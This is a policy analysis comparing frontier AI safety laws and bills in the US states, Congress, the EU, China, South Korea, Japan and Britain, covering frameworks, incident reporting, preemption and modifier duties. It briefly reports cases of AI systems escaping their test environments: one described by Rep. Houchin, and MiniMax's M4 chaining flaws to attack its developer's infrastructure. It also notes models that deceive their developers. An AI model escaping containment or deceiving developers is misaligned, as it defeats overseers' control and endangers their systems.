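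Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum standard of safety. A developer can comply fully by writing a policy with low safety standards and following it. If it later finds those standards inconvenient, it can publish an updated policy.

The design may also discourage good frameworks. If a company promises a specific test by a specific date and doesn't run it, the attorney general can prove the violation in court. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise every developer to promise something vague, such as "appropriate evaluation", which leaves the attorney general almost nothing to prove.

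The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how such a case might go. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. If ambiguity in a framework counts in the company's favour, companies can benefit from drafting their frameworks poorly.

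Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's original bill, which required reasonable protections and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Hochul's complaint about specificity still partly applies to that bill, since a court would have had to decide what is "unreasonable" without any agreed measure. The group also proposed that agencies set formal standards and update them, which seems better because a state could require a few minimum safeguards and leave the rest to the companies.

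No state agency clearly has that power today. New York's new office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but the text is about information and probably would not support a limit on what a company may release. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions each year.

On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed going further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a plan for baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, a state power to shut AI down in an emergency, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI. This is still only a proposal, but it calls for outside oversight and safety standards that companies do not write themselves, both of which were central to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

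### Integrators, deployers and suppliers

In the loan example, the three laws bind only the developer. The software firm's added training is far below the threshold for a frontier developer, and the bank trained nothing. The laws don't require the cloud company that hosts the model to know its customers, or the data firm that labelled the training examples to check them. SB 53's special whistleblower rules would not protect a data firm worker who noticed something alarming, because they cover only a frontier developer's own employees. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors.

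Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts this narrow scope with the Colorado AI Act, which also reached companies that use high-risk systems. The narrow scope is defensible for a law about biological weapons, where the developer can do more than its customers to prevent harm. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks carried out through an integrator's programming tool, because the integrator may be the only company that knows who the attacker is.

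The laws also do little to help downstream companies protect themselves. The states have no counterpart to the EU's duty to inform integrators, so the software firm gets only the public report. That report lists languages and intended uses and, if the developer is large, summarizes catastrophic risks, but it would not help the firm find bias in loan decisions.

Nothing in New York's act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The developer can therefore argue that an integrator or a bank is responsible, although the act imposes no obligations on either.

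## How do the bills before Congress compare with the laws in force?

Congress is considering several proposals for frontier models but has passed none. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that the two had published in June. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since announced a revised FRONTIER Act, but she released only a summary and promised the full text later, so a close comparison with the laws in force has to start from the July version.

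### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives bill resembles California law. It gives large frontier developers nearly the same duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

The bill's main addition is a federal minimum for these frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set the minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and then review them at least once a year. A company whose risk thresholds are too high to matter can satisfy California's law, but it might not satisfy the Under Secretary. The bill doesn't specify how strict the requirements must be, so their strictness would depend largely on who holds the post.

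Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the same basic facts that the states require, along with any catastrophic risk assessments done under the developer's framework and their results. The developer may redact the published version but must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The states only require developers to keep the redacted material for five years.

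The bill's rule against false statements is weaker than those in the state laws. It forbids a developer to *knowingly* make an inaccurate statement in a release report. A false claim on the company's website that outside experts had tested a model could violate California's law, but this part of the bill would not cover it.

The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents is similar to the states' list, but it covers more cases of stolen model weights and loss of control. Under the state laws, these generally count only if somebody dies or is injured. The bill would require the developer to report any unauthorised access to the weights, and any loss of control, within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. Its rules on models that deceive their developers and on imminent dangers are nearly the same as the states' rules.

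Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, described a recent escape in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. If nobody was hurt, the state laws would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. The bill would probably require a report for the escape alone, but it never defines "loss of control", so a company that prefers not to report could call such an escape a software fault.

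The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the states' thresholds but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the ways a model might contribute. Suppose that in the hospital attack, a criminal directs the model at every step and 60 patients suffer serious injuries. The state laws probably don't apply, because a human was supervising, but the FRONTIER Act could apply if the model gave help that was not publicly available. If the attack instead caused only one death, it would still be too small to report.

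Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate one. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Unlike the state fines, these would also apply to a start-up with a huge model and little revenue.

The July text does not protect whistleblowers. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee who does so has no protection against being fired for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations. The June draft had protected employees across the whole industry.

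### When do a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk?

The bill also contains something that none of the three state laws has, a definition of when a developer has done enough. "Acceptable" mitigation is whatever ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed outside verifiers would apply this standard to the very large developers. In symbols, a model passes if

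B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. The bill doesn't require anyone to use money as the unit, but a verifier needs some common unit to compare the two sides.

Suppose the example developer expects its model to bring $5 billion in benefits over its time on the market, and the catastrophe is an engineered virus that kills 100,000 people. If we value each life at $10 million for this example, the loss is $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the catastrophe is below 0.5 percent.

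| Estimated probability | Expected loss if 100,000 people die | Expected loss if 10 million people die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million (passes) | $1 billion (passes) |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion (passes) | $100 billion (fails) |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion (fails) | $1 trillion (fails) |

Two competent verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten on the probability of an event that has never happened. Tests can measure what a model knows about viruses, but they reveal little about how many people would try to make a virus or how many would succeed in a laboratory. In the middle column, the model passes comfortably if the verifier estimates 1 in 1,000 but fails if the estimate is 1 in 100.

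The benefit is nearly as uncertain. If a competitor already sells a model that is almost as good, this one may add only $500 million to the benefit people would have had anyway. The limit then falls to 1 in 2,000, and the first verifier must also fail the model. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the total benefit or only the addition. The developer will argue for the total and will also supply most of the forecasts.

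Even with perfect estimates, a model worth $100 billion could pass the test with a just under 10 percent chance of causing the same pandemic, which hardly anyone would call acceptable. The people who die also may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

The test also doesn't account for whether a cheap safeguard is available. If a $10 million filter would halve a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would prevent $500 million in expected losses. But the model already passes without the filter, so the definition gives the developer no reason to add it, though negligence law often would. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. For a very valuable model, the bill's standard is therefore lower than ordinary care.

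Weighing benefits has some merit, since the ability that helps a hospital's attackers also helps its security staff. The test also gives outsiders a better way to judge a company than asking whether it kept its own promises. It would be more convincing if it also set a limit on risk that no benefit could justify exceeding and required companies to take cheap precautions.

A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), avoids the balancing. Federal agencies would sort models into published hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Officials would still have to assign each model to a level, but they would not have to judge the model's worth.

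The bill also leaves unclear what happens to a model that fails the test. Within 14 days, the developer must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about the recommended corrections, but the bill does not list refusing to make them as a violation. The Under Secretary could make some corrections mandatory by regulation, but under the bill itself only an imminent risk leads directly towards an order.

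### The power to stop a model

If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce can order its developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

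The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material possibility of disaster. On a literal reading, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon presents a risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack, so the Secretary could act early. A developer would reply that "imminent" has to mean more than this, and a court would have to decide.

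Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If the software firm in the loan example had fine-tuned its own copy of an open-weight model subject to an order, it could argue that it acted alone and was not bound, even though the order covered its version of the model.

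The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also leave the government without an alternative if the procedure proved too narrow.

### Revisions and rival proposals

Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of her updated bill on 19 November 2026. The update would preserve stronger state laws and add corrective orders. These orders could close a gap in the July text, which might let a developer keep selling a model after being told its safeguards were inadequate.

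Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). An outline creates no legal duties to compare with those in the state laws, so for now it matters mainly politically. Members of both parties want to go further than transparency, but they have not settled on one bill.

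In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. Nobody had published a text of the bill by mid-September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

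A duty of care would change the law more than any clause of the FRONTIER Act. A developer could follow its own framework and publish every report, yet still break the law by designing its model carelessly. The duty's effect would depend largely on whether injured people could sue or only the government could enforce it.

Some companies have proposed legislation too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make keeping a dangerous model off the market harder than it is today.

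While Congress negotiates, the White House has relied on a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

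The Accord covers companies that other arrangements miss. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but is among the six, and so is Nvidia, whose main business is supplying chips. The Accord's timetable is also much faster than that of the FRONTIER Act, which would give large developers a year to write a framework. But breaking a voluntary commitment doesn't violate a statute, and a later administration could let the arrangement lapse. The companies would also need Congress to displace a state law, because an accord of this kind cannot.

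### One national rule or a federal minimum?

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could neither adopt nor enforce such laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. States could still regulate deployers such as the bank, protect children, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

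The preemption in July's FRONTIER Act is narrower than in the June draft, which would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, welcomed the change in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft's would have lasted three years.

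Supporters of one national rule argue that a model is the same product in every state. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, wants uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) notes that President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the substance of the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

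The better argument for a national rule is that a federal office could know more than a state one. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified information, which a state emergency office is unlikely to have. A federal office could also compare incidents across all the large developers and warn each about problems found at the others.

The three state laws differ little so far, and a company can meet all their deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shortest one. Because the states already make some allowance for equivalent federal standards, Congress could spare companies much of the duplicate paperwork without displacing state law. Companies do not yet face 50 different laws, but the worry that they will is reasonable because more states are considering bills.

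Under a federal minimum, every developer would have the federal duties and states could add stricter ones. One argument for this is that if Congress removes the state laws and the federal rules then fail, neither would be in force. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a more practical concern about the bill, which gives nearly all the work to the new Under Secretary and never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department group that already tests models. The bill also provides no general budget for the new office, only fees to cover the cost of registration.

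States have also been useful for testing policy, and CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy". It finds that their modest experiments became law while the most demanding ones failed. Congress can copy Illinois's audits only because Illinois was free to go further than California. An Institute for Law & AI commentary advised Congress not to pass the June draft, but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers an excellent first step.

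The July text also has problems that supporters of a national rule should want to fix:

- Preemption has no start date of its own, so it would presumably begin on enactment, while large developers would have a year to adopt their federal frameworks. For months, no law might require one.
- The word "new" could mean obligations created after the Act, in which case SB 53 would survive. The sponsors' summary points the other way, but a court would begin with the text.
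- The three displaced areas do not clearly include a direct safety standard. A state that required a particular safeguard before release could argue that its law was neither a disclosure rule nor an audit nor an incident report. The bill might then remove the mild state laws and leave room for much stricter ones, such as the baseline safety standards Newsom proposed in November.

For now, the case for a federal minimum is stronger. Uniformity would bring modest benefits while only three similar laws exist, and the federal office that would replace them has no staff, rules or record. That could change once the office is working and more states have passed laws that conflict. A federal minimum would be hard to pass, however, because preemption is what many companies and Republicans hope to gain from a federal law. Jung argues that a federal law will take a bipartisan compromise, and Trahan's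 revision withdraws much of what her side had offered.

### The EU, the states and the FRONTIER Act compared

The EU column includes the Code of Practice where the AI Act gives no detail, and the last column describes the July version of the bill.

| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Systemic risk, including large-scale harm to health, security and fundamental rights | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Same thresholds, with cyber weapons added to the causes |
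| Framework | Detailed contents in the code; the company sets its own limits | The company writes its own and must follow it | Same, with federal minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the AI Office can test models | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028; none required in the other two | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
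| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others; weight theft and loss of control generally count only if someone is hurt | 72 hours; weight theft and loss of control count without injury |
| Internal use | Unclear for models the company never sells | Regular confidential summaries of risk assessments | Regular summaries; emergency orders also apply |
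| Duties beyond the developer | Yes, for integrators, modifiers and deployers | None | None, except for some people bound by emergency orders |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in these laws | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalties for developers | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day and prison for defying an order |

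For the loan applicant, the most important difference is who has duties. The EU's rules place duties on companies along the value chain, although the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would place none on the software firm or the bank. An American applicant would therefore still depend on other laws, such as Colorado's and the general rules against discrimination, which the bill would leave in place.

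Who decides whether a model is safe enough matters more to a developer. State laws leave that decision to the company, and even Illinois's auditors will check only whether it followed its own framework. In the EU, the AI Office can reject the company's limits. As written, the FRONTIER Act would go furthest, with federal minimums for every large developer's framework and an outside opinion on whether the largest developers have done enough. How much this would add depends on regulations that nobody has written yet and on estimates as uncertain as those in the pandemic example.

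None of the laws requires approval before release, but they also differ in what a government can do about a dangerous model. If a large developer in California publishes a frightening test result and releases the model anyway, the state can seek a fine only if the company broke its own framework or another reporting rule. The EU can take the model off the market and impose a much larger fine, up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. Fines for a single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would take 1,500 days to reach that amount. The bill's emergency orders would therefore matter far more than its ordinary fines. They could stop a model even before release, but only if the expected disaster is large enough. An attack that closes several hospitals and kills one patient would not meet the threshold, though the EU could treat it as evidence of a systemic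 risk.

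## How do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom assign these duties?

The American frontier laws base duties on the model and the computing used to train it, and the EU adds rules for particular uses. China mainly regulates the services companies offer to the public, and Britain regulates how AI is used. South Korea has separate duties for large models and for sensitive uses. Japan has so far mostly asked companies to cooperate, although its government now wants binding duties for the most advanced AI.

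### China: whoever offers the service

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other departments in 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and laboratories that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public there.

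The main duty falls on the "provider" of the service, which can be the developer or an integrator. A provider is responsible for the output much as a publisher is for its content. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it discovers a customer using the service for something illegal, it must warn, restrict or cut off that customer, keep the records and report the matter. In the hospital case, these duties would apply to the developer if the attacker used its public chatbot, but only once the developer noticed.

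A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. Officials apply this category to most public chatbots. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, the basis for a later national standard, describes what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

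This is formally a filing, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it before launching. The EU and the US states have no such check before release. An integrator whose app only calls a model that has already been accepted can use a simpler registration with the local office, so the company that first offered the model does most of the testing.

Labelling rules in force since September 2025 divide duties among more parties. Providers must put a visible or audible label on certain AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for those labels. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), labelling and new rules for particular sectors drove enforcement this year. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) names Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps the CAC sanctioned.

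These rules strictly control what a model tells the public but do much less to address the harm it could do to computer networks. The newer measures on dangerous capabilities are mostly guidance or plans. Mills reports that the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models, but earlier versions were technical guidance with no penalties of their own. China is also preparing safety standards that cover development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but the reports it collects give no timetable.

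For now, Chinese developers decide many of these duties themselves. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax tested its new M4 model and found it could break published encryption schemes. The model could also link several software flaws together to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and plans to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. At about the same time, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Ma presents both as the companies' own measures, which suggests that no rule required them.

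Chinese courts may also put pressure on developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports a Supreme People's Court opinion under which the provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous the AI is, the greater the duty of care developers and providers have relative to users. This could eventually matter for a developer that released a model like M4 without precautions, but only after someone had been harmed.

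### South Korea: large models and sensitive uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires a company whose AI was trained with more than a set amount of compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American laws. The AI must also use the most advanced technology and pose broad and serious risks to life, safety or basic rights. The example developer meets the compute threshold but could still dispute the other conditions. This duty has no revenue test, so it could also cover a start-up that earns very little.

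The duties for "high-impact" AI depend on the field in which it is used, regardless of compute. The Act lists fields such as energy, health care, hiring and loan screening, which is the use in this report's example. A company that offers a high-impact product must have a risk management plan, be able to explain the product's results as far as that is technically feasible, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records of all this. The software firm therefore has duties in South Korea even though its added training is far below 10^26 operations.

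The bank's position is less clear. The Act puts duties on companies that develop AI and on companies that offer products or services with it, and it treats those who receive such a product as "users". The bank looks like a user because it buys the screening tool for its own staff, but it could also be offering a service because it sells loans with the tool's help. If it is only a user, it has no duty under the high-impact rules, even though it decides how much weight to give the tool's recommendation.

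Lawyers and companies complain about this sort of uncertainty. In Kim Dong-won's *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (2026), Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee says it is unclear which companies have which duties. Kang also says the procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims are inadequate when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident. Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) found that industry was still unhappy with the criteria for "high-impact" in July. Amendments took effect that month, but they covered matters such as priority for AI products in public purchasing and help for people who struggle to use AI.

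South Korea's penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and it applies only to a company that doesn't tell users they are dealing with AI, doesn't appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeys an order from the ministry. A developer that never assessed its model's risks could be fined only if it refused a ministry order to do so.

Even these fines are on hold until January 2027, under a grace period the government announced when the Act took effect. Kim Si-so (2026), in *Employers' Federation: Extend the AI Basic Act's Suspension of Sanctions*, reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation wants the grace period extended because the detailed criteria are not settled, and that smaller companies and start-ups also say they aren't ready. This is a reasonable objection to fining a firm that can't tell whether its product is high-impact, but it is much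 weaker for Article 32, because a developer knows how much computing it used and only a few companies in the world come near the threshold.

*AWS: South Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference Case for Global Regulation* (Shim, 2026) describes the Act's first-year emphasis on guidance over punishment as a possible example for other countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a year without fines provides little evidence about whether the duties work.

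### Japan: cooperation, for the moment

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote the use of AI. Companies must cooperate with government measures. The government may investigate AI providers and give them guidance, but it cannot fine a company that ignores the guidance. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes the state's authority under the law as weak.

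Japan's government has since relied on persuasion. In June 2026 it responded to the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks with a draft plan for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers (Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). It then asked companies, including overseas companies that serve Japan, to disclose how they collect training data (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026). The request is not binding, whereas EU law requires a summary of the training data. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) found the Japanese public sceptical of the request because companies are not obliged to comply.

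The one real advantage of soft law here is that officials can ask for something new within weeks, and a company that wants good relations with the government may well agree. But most of the leading developers are foreign, and a company that sees a request as expensive can decline it without legal penalty.

In November the government moved towards binding rules. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Law Review* (2026) describes a working-group draft of 11 November under which companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The state could then issue recommendations, followed by orders backed by penalties. A bill outline published on 27 November would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proposals include fines of up to 100 million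 yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections, and that they would cover foreign developers.

None of this is law yet. A performance threshold could cover small but dangerous models, but like any capability test, it gives companies a reason not to find out what their models can do. Japan could reduce that problem by letting officials run the tests.

### The United Kingdom: existing regulators and voluntary tests

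Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply the law of their own sectors, so the main duty usually falls on the organisation that uses the AI. Whatever the size of the model, a British bank in the loan example would answer to the financial regulator for how it treats customers and to the data protection regulator for how it uses their data, and a rejected applicant could sue under equality law.

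This approach works only if regulators have enough capacity and the laws give enough protection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds that many regulators lack the money, powers or technical expertise. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 on a legal analysis by the data rights agency AWO, which found that in some settings data protection and equality law often fail to protect people or give them an effective remedy.

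No UK sector regulator is responsible for a frontier model as such. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests such models before and after release, but developers take part voluntarily. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In 2024, a parliamentary committee was concerned by suggestions that developers had not let the institute test unreleased models, despite their promises at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

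*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, calls the institute's work invaluable but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident. If the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. The committee lists ten gaps, including no mandatory incident reporting, no controls on models used inside a company, and no power to stop a release.

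An earlier government plan would have closed some of these gaps. The Tony Blair Institute described a bill in preparation that would make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, but no frontier AI law followed. Ministers have since given mixed signals. In a September letter to the committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), proposes an international agreement but no frontier AI bill.

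A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to ruling out an AI law. He told the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" and that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The committee gives his worry some support, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. But South Korea is in much the same position and passed a law by itself. Because it hasn't started fining anyone, its experience doesn't yet show whether developers would withhold models from a mid-sized country that enforced such a law.

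Britain does have a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health and energy, cover data centres and IT contractors, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. In the hospital case, the victims would have to report the attack within a day, but the developer of the model would have no duty to report anything. The bill would be the obvious place to add such a duty, and the government is considering using it to collect reports of AI incidents and near misses.

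### Does the duty follow the model, the service or the use?

The four countries assign duties very differently in the two running examples and in the case of a powerful model that a developer uses only internally.

| | Biased loan tool | Attack on hospitals | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Outside the generative AI rules if sold only to banks | Provider of a public service must act once it discovers the misuse | Outside the generative AI rules |
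| South Korea | High-impact duties for the software firm; the bank's position is unclear | Developer above the threshold must assess risks and prepare for incidents | Probably outside, since the Act covers those who develop *and provide* AI |
| Japan | Guidance only | Guidance only; the planned bill would require preventive measures | No binding duty |
| United Kingdom | Bank answers to existing regulators | No specific duty for the developer | No binding duty; voluntary tests only |

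A duty attached to the model, like the one in South Korea's Article 32, applies to the developer but does not cover smaller models or the bank's cut-off score.

China attaches these duties to the service, so they cover small models as well as large ones and give officials an identifiable company to deal with. But a company can avoid the generative AI rules by not dealing with the public. For the loan tool, Chinese data protection law partly makes up for this, because it requires the bank to make automated decisions fairly and lets people object to those made by a machine alone. No comparable rule covers a dangerous model in a laboratory.

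Rules about use protect the loan applicant best, because they apply whichever model is used. They do almost nothing to stop the hospital attacker, who has no licence to lose and would ignore a requirement to file a risk management plan.

South Korea has the most complete set of written duties because it regulates both the model and its use. China applies the most demanding checks, though mainly on content. A developer deciding how to spend its compliance budget would prioritize China over South Korea, at least until the South Korean government decides what happens to its fines in January.

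## Who is responsible once a model is modified or its weights are released?

Most of these rules bind the company that trained a model or offers it to others. That company is easy to identify until someone else trains the model further, combines it with another model, or passes on a changed copy. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the change creates a new model with a new responsible company, and which duties the original developer keeps.

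### The one-third test

The AI Act recognises that a company can turn one model into another by modifying it, but it does not specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses this test:

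Compute used for the modification > one third of the original model's training compute

The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same documents takes more compute. Under the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters cancels out, so the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer.

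If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 operations (a third of 10^25) if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3×10^22 (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to cover only the modification in its technical file and its information for integrators, and only the data it added in its copyright policy and public summary. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties to assess risks, report incidents and secure the model. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

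### Does the software firm become a provider?

In the loan example, the threshold is a third of the developer's 3×10^26 operations, or 10^26. The software firm used 2×10^22, one five-thousandth of that, to train on about 3.3 billion tokens. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 17 trillion tokens and cost about $110 million in chip time.

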